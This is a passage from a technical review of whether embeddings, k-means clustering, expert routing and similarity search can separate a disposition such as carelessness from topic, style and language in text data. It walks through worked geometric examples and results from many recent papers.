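The variance of the embeddings explains how both results can be true. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the direction that separates the average positive review from the average negative one holds 4.3% of the total variance, so it also accounts for 4.3% of the average squared distance between two random reviews. Splitting the reviews into a positive and a negative cluster can therefore reduce the total that k-means minimizes by at most 4.3%. Any two-way split that reduces this total more, perhaps one between comedies and thrillers, is a better solution for k-means. The probe can still separate the reviews by sentiment because it can put a large weight on the sentiment direction and almost none on the rest.

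Naser Moghadasi then trained a small network on 4,000 labeled sentences to do the stretching, which raised the ranking score for Qwen3-Embedding-4B from 64.3 to 90.3. But the new vectors captured less of the sentences' general meaning. For another encoder, the correlation with human similarity scores fell from 82.5 to 42.4. Appending the new vector to the original embedding avoided most of that loss.

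The cosine margins are weaker evidence than the rankings and the variance. When Naser Moghadasi tested nine attributes on three encoders, even topic had a margin of only 0.02 to 0.08. The size of a margin also depends partly on how tightly an encoder packs its vectors. In the same test, the probe for hate speech did slightly worse than always choosing the most common label, so hate speech wasn't recoverable. Yet the best model in the study by Sun and colleagues detected implicit hate speech with 80.2% accuracy, so results on one dataset may not carry over to another.

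The same mismatch appears with persona, a trait closer to a disposition. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tested whether the internal vectors of three language models can be used to identify which of 30 personas is active. Linear probes reached AUCs of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80, while nearest neighbors by cosine reached about 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. Keeping only ten of the 4,096 directions, chosen using labels, raised the nearest-neighbor results to 0.91, 0.66 and 0.71.

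A small distance between vectors can also mislead. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared different ways of extracting a vector for the same sentence from RoBERTa. The vectors lay close together but performed very differently on the same tasks.

### Erasing a known confounder

A text's source and language, like its topic, can dominate the distances between embeddings. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) clustered tweets by US senators together with summaries of congressional bills. Some clusters contained mostly tweets or mostly bills instead of mixing both by policy area. The paper uses the term "confounders" for attributes like source and language, which affect similarity but are irrelevant to the analysis. One likely cause of the split by source is that training batches often come from a single source,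 so few examples teach an encoder to place texts from different sources close together.

Their remedy is linear concept erasure, and specifically an existing method called LEACE. It works as follows:

1. Embed every text and label it with the attribute to remove, such as its language.
2. Compute Σ_XX, which records how the coordinates vary together, and Σ_XC, which records how each coordinate varies with the label.
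3. Whiten the embeddings by multiplying them by W = Σ_XX^(−1/2).
4. Delete the directions in which the whitened embeddings vary with the label.
5. Undo the whitening and shift the result so that the average embedding is the same as before.

Together, the steps turn an embedding x into Px + b, where

P = I − W⁺(WΣ_XC)(WΣ_XC)⁺W and b = μ − Pμ.

Here I is the identity matrix, μ is the average embedding, and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which reverses a multiplication as far as possible. After this transformation, no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. Among all linear maps with a shift that achieve this, LEACE moves the embeddings least on average.

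Fan and colleagues tested it on ten encoders. For clustering, they report how pure the clusters are with respect to 21 policy categories. For pairs of summaries that describe the same court case but differ in source or language, they report how often a summary's nearest neighbor is the other summary in its pair.

| Texts | Encoder | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspaper articles | GIST-small | Purity | 0.380 | 0.549 |
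| Bills, articles and executive orders | GIST-small | Purity | 0.330 | 0.483 |
| Case summaries from LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-small | Counterpart found | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| Case summaries in German and Italian | E5-large | Counterpart found | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Case summaries in German and Italian | MiniLM | Counterpart found | 0.003 | 0.023 |

Clustering improved for every encoder and every combination of sources. Erasers fitted to one dataset also did not hurt performance on standard search and similarity tests. The last two rows show that how well erasure works depends on how much of the cases' content the embeddings already capture. E5-large is multilingual, and its embeddings captured that content as well as the language. MiniLM's embeddings evidently captured much less of it, so little was left to match once the language was removed.

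Erasure helped most when a single direction accounted for a large share of the variance. It didn't help with English news articles from dozens of sources, many of which supplied only a few. It also requires a label for each confounder, so unlabeled confounders stay in the embedding.

A developer looking for a disposition could try erasing topic, which is much easier to label. In the invented encoder with one axis for topic and one for disposition, this works perfectly if half of the answers on each topic are careless. Erasure removes the topic coordinate, however large it was, and leaves the disposition coordinate at 1 for careless answers and −1 for careful ones.

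Removing topic with LEACE goes wrong if carelessness and topic are correlated. Suppose 90% of the medical answers and 10% of the cooking answers are careless. The correlation is then 0.8, and LEACE also subtracts the part of the disposition coordinate that topic predicts. This leaves careless medical answers at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, careless cooking answers at 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and careful cooking answers at −0.2. The careless medical answers are now closer to the careful cooking answers than to the careless ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can distort the remaining content when that content depends on the confounder. Removing topic from a real embedding also leaves format, length and all its other features in place, and any of these may outweigh the disposition.

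### Naming the grouping in an instruction

An ordinary encoder gives each text one embedding, while an instruction-conditioned encoder also takes a description of the desired grouping and so can give the same text several. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) gives the example of an article about a business deal in Japan, which belongs with business news when the instruction is about topic and with other news from Japan when it is about location.

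Developers usually train instruction-following text encoders contrastively on texts paired with instructions. Luo and Chatziafratis tested whether one such encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, places a customer message closer to one with the same emotion when the instruction specifies emotion, and closer to one with the same intent when it specifies intent. It scored 190, on a scale where an encoder that ignores the instruction scores 100 and one that always follows it scores 200.

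Luo and Chatziafratis also steered an ordinary encoder without training it. A chat model processes the text followed by a question, such as where the events took place. Just before the model answers, they record how much attention it gives to each word, and use those weights when the encoder combines its word vectors into one embedding. On news articles, a probe could already recover the country from the original embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy, and steering changed this by less than a point. But agreement between the clusters and the countries rose by 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. Steering gave more weight in the distances to information the embeddings already contained, as stretching an axis does.

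For four of the five encoders, the gain was two to six times larger when an article named the country or its people than when it only implied the location. This suggests that the encoders will capture dispositions poorly, because a careless answer, for example, rarely contains a word for carelessness. Tests of these encoders also focus on attributes that a reader can usually point to in the text. The tests in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) cover topic, location, language, intent and emotion.

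Generic instructions help less than training on labels. Naser Moghadasi switched one encoder from its search mode to its classification mode, which raised its sentiment ranking score from 63.2 to 73.8. A small network trained on labels reached 85.1 with the same encoder. Sun and colleagues consider instructions promising but caution that a model that follows them may still miss stance or social meaning.

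An instruction has a practical advantage over erasure or a trained network, because the developer only has to describe the behavior, without labeling any examples. But the developer can't write the instruction without first suspecting that the data contains the behavior.

### Encoders that ignore style

To make embeddings depend on facts and not on style, Adeola had a language model write two versions of each of 83,263 short texts. One kept the facts but changed the style, usually at much greater length. The other kept the wording but changed one fact, for instance replacing magnesium with beryllium in a physics abstract. In 99.58% of the test cases, the starting encoder scored the version with the wrong fact as more similar to the original. That version's average cosine similarity with the original was 0.992, against 0.827 for the faithful rewrite. A medical answer with one wrong dose is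 also a near-copy of the correct answer, so an ordinary encoder would probably give the two nearly the same embedding.

Adeola then trained the encoder with the faithful rewrites as positives and the altered copies as negatives. It still scored the altered copy higher in about 71% of test cases, but it became much less sensitive to style. On a separate collection of texts rewritten in several styles, the average cosine between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But when Adeola searched that collection for other versions of a text, the share of correct results fell from 98.8% to 88.4%, and a classifier that used the embeddings to recognize entailment dropped from 71% to 53%.

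The encoder's insensitivity to style is a problem if the behavior is a matter of style. Flattery, brusqueness and overconfidence can all leave the facts of an answer unchanged. If an encoder gave a hedged and an overconfident version of an answer exactly the same embedding, no clustering or choice of weights could separate them. Adeola's encoder doesn't discard style completely, but its training pushes it in that direction, and Adeola didn't test whether it can still group texts by style. The person who writes the training pairs also decides what counts as style. For example, Adeola let the faithful rewrites change their rhetorical framing, which could easily include how confident they sound.

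Ordinary encoders capture some style. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) started with two sets of texts. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's three-line news items cover many topics in one style. They had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's stories in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's items in Queneau's styles, producing four classes of text. They then ran k-means with four clusters on embeddings from 12 models and averaged two standard scores for how well the clusters matched the classes.

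A clustering that only separated the bus stories from everything else, and split each half at random, would score 0.5. In English, the best model scored 0.75 and the worst 0.43 with full embeddings. So some encoders keep enough style to affect clusters, while others do no better than sorting by topic alone. But Queneau's styles are deliberately extreme, so a slightly overconfident tone would be harder to detect.

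### Comparing embeddings with human groupings

Experts sometimes group texts by distinctions that embeddings miss. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) had experts arrange sets of 20 statements on a flat canvas, with similar statements close together. Six experts arranged Danish statements about responsible AI and the future of welfare, and another six arranged descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI. For every three statements, the researchers checked which of two was closer to the third, then compared the experts with each other and with 32 embedding models.

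The measure of agreement is α = 2p − 1, where p is the share of cases in which two arrangements agree, so guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. For the best models, α was lower than between experts by 0.18 on welfare, 0.27 on responsible AI and 0.16 on the US data. The gaps in p are half as large. On responsible AI, for example, two experts agreed in about 82% of cases, and the best model agreed with an expert in about 69%. Rewording the models' instructions raised α by at most 0.08.

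Rystrøm and colleagues also read the cases where the best model disagreed most clearly with the experts. The model mostly matched statements by vocabulary and topic, whereas the experts matched them by the problem they described. For example, the experts separated deliberate manipulation with AI, systemic bias, and the difficulty of checking AI-generated facts, because these have different causes and call for different policies. The model grouped all three together. A developer who deleted that group to remove manipulation would also lose the material on bias and fact-checking.

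The gap also appeared in clustering, though less clearly. Rystrøm and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement between two clusterings and 1 for identical ones. On the Danish data, pairs of experts scored 0.33, higher than any model scored with the experts, but the difference wasn't always statistically significant. On the US data, the experts' score was only middling, although no model did significantly better. Even people with similar training grouped the same 20 statements fairly differently, so the models may have fallen short partly because there is no single correct grouping.

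## How clustering and routing fix the groups

Clustering and routing sort texts into definite groups based on the embeddings an encoder gives them. Either step can discard a distinction that the embeddings contain.

### K-means and nearest-centroid routing

From K starting centers, often chosen at random, k-means alternates between assigning each embedding to the nearest center and moving each center to the average of its embeddings. The aim is to find the K clusters with the smallest total

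Σₖ Σ_{x in Cₖ} ‖x − μₖ‖²

where Cₖ is a cluster and μₖ is its centroid. Neither step ever increases this total, so the algorithm always stops, but it can stop before it reaches the smallest total. In the invented encoder with the topic axis tripled, the careless and careful medical answers are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the careless and careful cooking answers are at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). If the two careless answers are the starting centers, each careful answer joins the careless one on its topic. The clusters are medicine and cooking, with a total of 4.

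If the two medical answers are the starting centers, the careless cooking answer joins the careless medical one, because its squared distance is 36 to that center and 40 to the other. The centers move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no assignment changes after that. The answers are now split into careless and careful clusters, with a total squared distance of 36. K-means can therefore find a disposition by luck, but developers often run it from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest total, which in this example discards the split by disposition.

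A nearest-centroid router can lose the same distinction when a new text arrives. A text x is closer to μ₁ than to μ₂ exactly when

2x·(μ₁ − μ₂) > ‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₂‖².

The text affects this test only through its dot product with the difference between the centroids. For the medicine and cooking clusters, the centroids are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so the test becomes 12x₁ > 0, where x₁ is the topic coordinate. The disposition coordinate drops out, so careless and careful medical answers always go to the same cluster, even though this encoder separates them perfectly.

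The number of clusters also limits how fine the distinctions can be. Suppose a dataset covers ten well-separated topics, each with careful and careless answers a short distance apart. With K = 10, the best clustering gives each topic one cluster, and every cluster mixes careful and careless answers. An eleventh cluster can split one topic by care, but splitting all ten takes K = 20. Real topics also have subtopics, and the best clustering uses extra clusters wherever they reduce the total most. A medical topic may split into heart disease and skin conditions long before it splits into careful and careless answers.

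*Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li et al., 2023) clustered the same web text at several levels of detail and listed the five most typical words of each cluster. With eight clusters, none of the lists included words about sex, but with 32, one list was "sex", "women", "porn", "dating" and "girls". A developer who wanted to remove pornography would need the finer clustering and would probably still lose some harmless text about dating.

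### One pipeline, four kinds of vector

In *What the Router Sees Matters*, Pichlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2026) changed how a router's input vectors were formed and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. They took 10,000 examples from each of seven datasets. The datasets contain general multiple-choice questions in Korean and in Chinese, medical ones in English and in Chinese, open-ended English questions, questions about car manuals, and requests to call software functions in 42 languages.

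They formed the vectors in four ways. Three of these combine the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, which are the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer:

- Average pooling takes the plain average, (1/T) Σₜ hₜ, where hₜ is the vector for token t and T is the number of tokens.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σₜ wₜhₜ, where wₜ reflects how much attention token t receives from all the tokens on average.
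- Funnel pooling, their own method, compresses the token vectors in three stages to 64 vectors, then 16, then one. Its training pulls a question's vector toward the vector of its reference answer and away from the answers to other questions.
- Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a separate text encoder, which they used as a strong baseline.

They scaled each vector to length one, then reduced it to 256 coordinates with UMAP, a method designed to preserve each point's near neighbors. They ran k-means with eight clusters, one more than the number of datasets, to see which datasets split or merged. They then trained one adapter on each cluster for the same number of steps and sent every test question to the adapter for the cluster with the nearest centroid.

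The adjusted Rand index measured how closely the clusters matched the source datasets. If R is the share of example pairs that the clusters and datasets both put together or both keep apart, and E is the share expected by chance, the index is (R − E)/(1 − E). The datasets differ strongly in language and format, so a high score suggests that the clusters follow those features and isn't a sign of quality. Average and attention pooling scored high at every layer, while Funnel pooling's score dropped in the middle layers.

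They also measured topic purity, the share of a cluster's examples that have its most common topic. A language model assigned the topics, and its labels matched human labels on 82 of 100 sampled English examples. The table compares the methods at layer 15, where the three pooling methods differed most. Its purity column gives the unweighted average over the eight clusters.

| Vector | Clusters with a single language | Average topic purity | Average task accuracy |
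|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 5 of 8 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Attention pooling | 5 of 8 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Funnel pooling | 1 of 8 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 1 of 8 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Average pooling mostly grouped by language, whereas Funnel pooling and Qwen3-Embedding-8B grouped more by topic. The difference is clearest in the function requests, which average pooling split roughly into English and other languages, while Funnel pooling split them by purpose into communication, travel and entertainment. The likely reason is that a request for a weather forecast gets much the same answer in any language, namely a call to the same function.

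But the gain in purity is modest, and Funnel pooling did worse on medicine. Average pooling produced two medical clusters, each in one language, with purities of 99% and 97%. Funnel pooling's two each mixed three languages and had purities of only 67% and 54%. A developer who wanted to remove medicine would probably prefer average pooling, because splitting a topic by language does no harm if the developer can delete both clusters, whereas deleting a mixed cluster also removes other topics. For travel requests, the developer would probably prefer Funnel pooling, whose travel cluster had a purity of 90%, compared with 60% for average pooling.

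Accuracy stayed between 0.65 and 0.67 despite these differences, so a developer who looked only at accuracy couldn't tell whether the system had an adapter for medicine, an adapter for Chinese, or neither. The gap between Qwen3-Embedding-8B and average pooling is mostly rounding, since their two-decimal scores on the seven datasets add up to the same total. Training one adapter per source dataset also gave 0.66. At other layers, the pooling methods scored between 0.64 and 0.66, except for attention pooling at layer 2, which scored 0.60 because it did badly on function requests.

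Accuracy doesn't even show clearly that the grouping helped. The eight adapters scored 0.66, a single adapter trained on all the data scored 0.63, and the model with no adapter scored 0.44. But Pichlmeier and colleagues gave the single adapter the same number of training steps as each of the eight, so the eight together had eight times as much training, which may explain some of their lead.

The study used only one backbone, Llama-3.1-8B, and didn't systematically test other numbers of clusters or UMAP settings. UMAP can distort distances, so another configuration might have changed the clusters. Two of the datasets are synthetic, and a language model judged most of the answers. The results still show that accuracy doesn't identify the grouping, because a few clear cases of different groupings with the same accuracy are enough. The study didn't look for clusters that follow a disposition.

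### Clusters as training domains

Gururangan and colleagues used clusters to train whole language models instead of adapters. Their method, cluster-branch-train-merge, represents each document by its tf-idf scores, which are high for words that appear often in that document but in few others. They reduced these scores to 100 coordinates and ran k-means, constrained to produce clusters of equal size. They made a copy of an existing language model for each cluster and trained each copy, or expert, only on its own cluster.

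To predict the next token, the system measures the distance d from the text so far to each centroid. It then averages the experts' predictions, weighting each expert in proportion to exp(−d²/T), where the constant T controls how strongly the nearest experts dominate. The developer can save compute by keeping only the few largest weights.

In tests with 2 to 128 clusters, 16 gave the best predictions at the largest training budget, 168 billion tokens. With more clusters, each expert had too little data. So a developer who chooses the number of clusters for performance may end up with coarser groups than removing a behavior would require.

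When documents were assigned to clusters at random, the experts together did worse than a single model trained on everything, which showed that the grouping was bad. Two sensible groupings were hard to tell apart by performance. On text from eight sources, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 8.3 for experts trained on eight clusters, 8.4 for experts trained on the eight sources, and 8.5 for a single model. On academic papers, the clusters only partly matched the fields of study. Most environmental science papers fell into one cluster, while physics and computer science papers were spread over several.

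Gururangan and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove an expert after training to filter out unwanted text, but they left this for future work. It seems plausible for pornography with 32 clusters but looks much harder for hate speech. When they tested the 16-cluster system on classifying tweets as hateful or not, the typical words for its top three experts included "software", "website" and "just". The test includes harmless tweets, so this doesn't show where the hateful text went during training. But if the hateful tweets were routed to the same experts, removing those experts would also remove a lot of ordinary text about software and websites.

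Grouping text by tf-idf assumes that word choice defines a domain. *MoE-DisCo* (2026) has a similar limitation because it averages the embeddings of a sentence's tokens, ignoring their order. It then trains one expert on each k-means cluster.

Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, created up to 1,000 clusters by repeatedly splitting the widest one in two, then trained an adapter on each final cluster. Performance improved with more clusters, even within a single domain such as Python code. But 1,000 adapters, at about 172 MB each, need about 172 GB of storage. The system also merges the adapters closest to a prompt into one model, so if a developer deleted one, its share of the weight would go to neighboring adapters, which may have learned some of the same behavior.

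A router may also have to choose experts before the behavior appears in the text. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) describes experts trained on clusters of 1,024-byte sequences. During evaluation, the router gets only the first 256 bytes, and the experts it selects predict the other 768. If a text starts normally and turns harmful halfway through, the harmful part can't affect which experts are selected.

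### Routers that learn during training

In all of these systems, the developer fixes the groups before training the experts, so someone can first read a sample from each cluster and change the encoder or K if the clusters look wrong. A standard mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, also called experts, at each of several layers, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The router learns at the same time as the rest of the model, so nobody chooses the groups directly.

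The router multiplies a token's hidden state h by a table of learned weights P, which gives one score per expert, and selects the experts with the highest scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that this makes routing another case of grouping by similarity. The scores for two tokens can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their hidden states:

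‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state therefore get nearly the same scores. But tokens with nearly the same scores can have quite different hidden states, because P can discard a difference between them, just as the medicine and cooking router discarded disposition.

Clustering and routing often group text by features other than topic. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) clustered tokens by how a standard model routed them and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. According to the survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), routers that choose once per sequence typically group by topic or discourse structure, while routers that choose for each token specialize more finely. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the later layers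 of the model OLMoE mostly do narrow jobs, such as promoting particular output tokens, on text about many subjects.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) counted how many unrelated things an expert covers. For each expert, they found the 20 interpretable features that best predicted when the model used it. They then generated a description of every feature and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters. If an expert handled one domain, its 20 features would all be in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. The count depends on the text encoder used to cluster the descriptions, but the encoder would have to be very inaccurate for experts to have one domain each.

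One cause may be load balancing, a common part of training that penalizes the router for using some experts much more than others. If a batch contains documents on only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to avoid the penalty.

Some experts also do work needed for every topic. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found sets of two to five experts per layer in three models that ranked near the top in almost all of the nine subject areas tested. In one layer, such a set received 70.5% of the routing weight. Suppressing one of these sets in DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. The paper didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. It also recorded routing at the last token by default, which may exaggerate the overlap between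 subjects if the questions all end in the same format.

When a developer deletes an expert from one of these models, every combination that includes the expert loses it, along with all the unrelated things it does. This is a bigger problem than any limit on the number of groups. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models, selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, which allows about 1.4 trillion combinations at each layer.

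Learned routing may reflect more than subject matter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared which experts were active on solutions to 30 competition math problems. The most-used experts overlapped by about 60% between two different AI models' solutions to the same problem. The overlap was at least as high between one model's solutions to different problems, and much higher between one model's solutions to the same problem. So which model wrote a solution affected routing about as much as which problem it solved. Differences in length or phrasing could explain the model's effect, and the researchers didn't test whether any expert responds to carelessness or another disposition.

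Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO to make experts easier to separate. Its router selects a pool of experts for each training document, and every token in the document can use only those experts. They also calculated the load-balancing penalty over many more documents at once, so that it no longer pushed a single document's tokens toward different experts. EMO's routing produced groups such as health, US politics and film reviews, although nobody had labeled the documents by topic.

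With all their experts, EMO scored 42.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and a standard model with the same architecture scored 42.4. EMO was one or two points behind on several other tests. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to each subject lowered EMO's performance by about one percentage point and the standard model's by more than ten. As with the adapters, the large difference in how the systems were divided appeared only when parts were deleted.

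That test shows that EMO can retain its knowledge of a subject after losing most of its experts. It doesn't show that deleting a subject's experts would remove that knowledge, because the remaining experts might still contain much of it. Wang, Bhagia and Min propose switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in children's products, but only as a future use. EMO's pools also favor whatever stays constant throughout a document. That is usually the topic, but it could also be a trait such as the author's carelessness, and Wang, Bhagia and Min don't describe any groups based on such traits.

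## Which sets of examples a similarity search can return

A similarity search returns the k examples that score highest against the query's vector, so unlike clustering, it forms a new group for each query. The group can include some members of a cluster and leave out others, so a search may find a behavior whose examples are split among several clusters. But there can still be sets of examples that no query returns.

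In the invented encoder with one axis for topic and one for disposition, the careless and careful medical answers are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the careless and careful cooking answers are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the score is the dot product, the top two answers for the query (1, 0) are the medical ones, and the top two for (0, 1) are the careless ones. No query returns the careless medical answer together with the careful cooking answer. Their vectors are opposites, so at least one of them scores zero or less. The other two answers are also opposites, so at least one of those scores zero or more, and the search can't rank both members of the first pair above it.

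A third coordinate fixes this. If it is 1 for the careless medical and careful cooking answers and −1 for the other two, the query (0, 0, 1) returns that pair. With only two coordinates, the problem gets worse as the dataset grows. If 1,000 vectors lie on a circle, the top two for any query are always neighbors, so a search can return only 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs.

### The rank of a relevance matrix

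Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions an encoder's vectors need to answer a given collection of queries correctly. They record the correct answers in a relevance matrix A, with a row for each query, a column for each document, and an entry of 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 if it isn't. The encoder's scores form a second matrix, B, of the same shape. If the vectors have d dimensions, B has rank at most d, which means that all its rows are combinations of at most d of them. The encoder succeeds if the relevant documents score higher than the irrelevant ones in every row of B. The number of dimensions it needs is therefore the smallest rank of any B that meets this condition.

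Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions the encoder needs is either the sign rank of A or one less. The sign rank, which mathematicians already study, is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries are positive where A has a 1 and negative where A has a 0. If B ranks every row correctly, each row has a threshold between its relevant and irrelevant scores. Subtracting each row's threshold from its scores gives a matrix with the right signs and raises the rank by at most one.

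The sign rank of a matrix can be arbitrarily high, so for any fixed number of dimensions there are collections of queries that no encoder can answer correctly. But the proof doesn't show which real queries are affected.

### Free embeddings and LIMIT

To see how many dimensions are enough in the best case, Weller and colleagues ran an experiment without any text. They took n documents and one query for every pair of documents, and gave each document and query a random vector of length one. They then adjusted the vectors directly, using a contrastive loss, until every query ranked its own pair highest. They kept adding documents until this failed, which happened at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 36 with 10, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45.

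A cubic curve fitted to these results gives a breaking point of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Both estimates are extrapolated a long way from 45 dimensions, and they assume that training finds suitable vectors whenever they exist.

They also built a dataset called LIMIT, in which each document lists things that an invented person likes and each query asks who likes one of them. Exactly two documents are relevant to each of the 1,000 queries. These documents all come from a set of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The full version adds 49,954 documents that are relevant to none of the queries. The table gives the share of relevant documents that each system returned. The first three systems use one vector per text, GTE-ModernColBERT uses several, and BM25 is an older method that matches words.

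| System | In the top 2 of 46 | In the top 100 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | 97.8% | 93.6% |

A lack of dimensions can't explain these poor scores on such easy questions. In the free-embedding experiment, 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents, and the encoders in the table have thousands. When Weller and colleagues trained a 32-dimensional encoder on the test questions themselves, it put 98.4% of the relevant documents in its top ten. Training on similar questions about other things never raised that figure above 2.8%, even with 1,024 dimensions. So even 32 dimensions were nearly enough to return the right answers, but the encoders didn't learn a general way to represent a list of likes.

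BM25 does well here because it gives each word its own coordinate and the queries repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for Qwen3 Embedding. A developer searching for a disposition would probably also have to match a query to documents that use different words.

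### How large a gap the search needs

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the number of dimensions limits retrieval much less than these experiments suggest. If relevant documents only have to score above irrelevant ones, however slightly, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make every set of k documents retrievable, no matter how many documents there are.

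The construction dates from 1985. It assigns each document a different number t and represents it by the vector (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ). A query's coordinates are then the coefficients of a polynomial, and its dot product with a document is the polynomial's value at t. A polynomial of degree 2k can change sign 2k times, which is enough to make it positive at any k of the numbers and negative at all the others. For example, if k = 1 and the documents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the query (−48.75, 14, −1) gives each document the score 0.25 − (t − 7)², which is positive only for document 7.

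Five dimensions are therefore always enough for pairs, and the breaking points that Weller and colleagues found come from their training method. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the free-embedding experiment with up to 240 documents. With the same contrastive loss, the number of dimensions needed again rose with the number of documents. With a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair separately, it stayed close to five. A likely reason is that the contrastive loss makes a query's two relevant documents compete with each other as well as with the irrelevant ones.

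The weakness of the polynomial construction is that the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents can be tiny. Bangachev and colleagues measure this gap with a margin m, defined for vectors of length one. Relevant documents must score at least τ + m and irrelevant ones at most τ − m, where τ is a threshold shared by all queries. For pairs among 1,000 documents, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that often store embeddings. A small margin also means that a slight change to a text can change the search results.

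Requiring a fixed margin brings back a limit that depends on the number of sets. Take two queries that should return different sets of k documents. Some document belongs to one set but not the other, so its scores for the two queries differ by at least 2m. The two query vectors must therefore be at least 2m apart. Only so many points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions, which gives a bound that Weller and colleagues proved:

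d ≥ log(number of sets) / log(1 + 1/m)

There are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of 10 documents among a million. Making every such set retrievable with a margin of 0.1 takes at least 52 dimensions, compared with 21 if the margin only has to be positive.

The formula gives only a minimum number of dimensions, which may not be enough. For all sets of 50 among 1,000 documents, it gives 82 dimensions at a margin of 0.1. But no number of dimensions would work at that margin, because the largest possible margin for sets of 50 is about 0.07. Even an arbitrarily small margin would take about 100 dimensions.

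Bangachev and colleagues also prove that the largest possible margin for sets of size k is about 1/(2√k), and that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n, where n is the number of documents, is enough to come close to it. Going from a million documents to a trillion only doubles log n. The constant in their proof is too large to suggest a practical number of dimensions, but this slow growth helps explain how encoders with about a thousand dimensions can search very large collections.

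### Searching for a single behavior

These results are about making every possible set retrievable, but a developer who wants to isolate a behavior needs to retrieve only one. A relevance matrix with a single row needs only one dimension, however many answers there are. That dimension could be a coordinate that is high for careless answers and low for careful ones. The encoders that Weller and colleagues tested have between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so the number of dimensions is usually less of a limit than the encoder's training, which mostly rewards matching subject matter and may not have produced such a coordinate.

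The developer also has to find a query whose vector points in the right direction. The theorems allow the query to be any vector, but a developer who types "careless medical answers" gets the vector that the encoder assigns to those words, which may be closer to articles about medical negligence than to careless medical answers.

*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) includes a test that comes close to searching for a disposition. The test has 507,729 conversations between people and chatbots and 40 queries, each describing a way a chatbot can fail, such as breaking a formatting rule several turns after the user set it and never correcting the mistake. On average, 28.9 conversations match each query.

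In *OBLIQ-IR*, Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder for hidden attributes like these. It improved on earlier systems in the benchmark's other four tasks, which include finding tweets that imply a political stance and passages by the same author. But its top 100 results contained only 4% of the matching conversations, and every change they tried to the training data made its ranking on this task worse. Forty queries never need more than 40 dimensions, because each query could have its own coordinate. The encoder has 3,072, so the failure must come from what it represents.

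Missing labels are unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. Language models produced the labels, so some are probably missing, and the 4% would be misleading if a good search returned many conversations that showed the failures but had no label. But when Tchuindjo and colleagues had a model check the top results of several search systems for missed matches, the average rose only from 28.9 to 32.1. With only 40 queries, the test is too small to measure modest differences between encoders.

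### Several vectors per text

Multi-vector search gives each text a set of vectors, often one per token, instead of a single one. If Q is the query's set and X is the document's, the usual score is

(1/|Q|) Σ_{q in Q} max_{x in X} q·x

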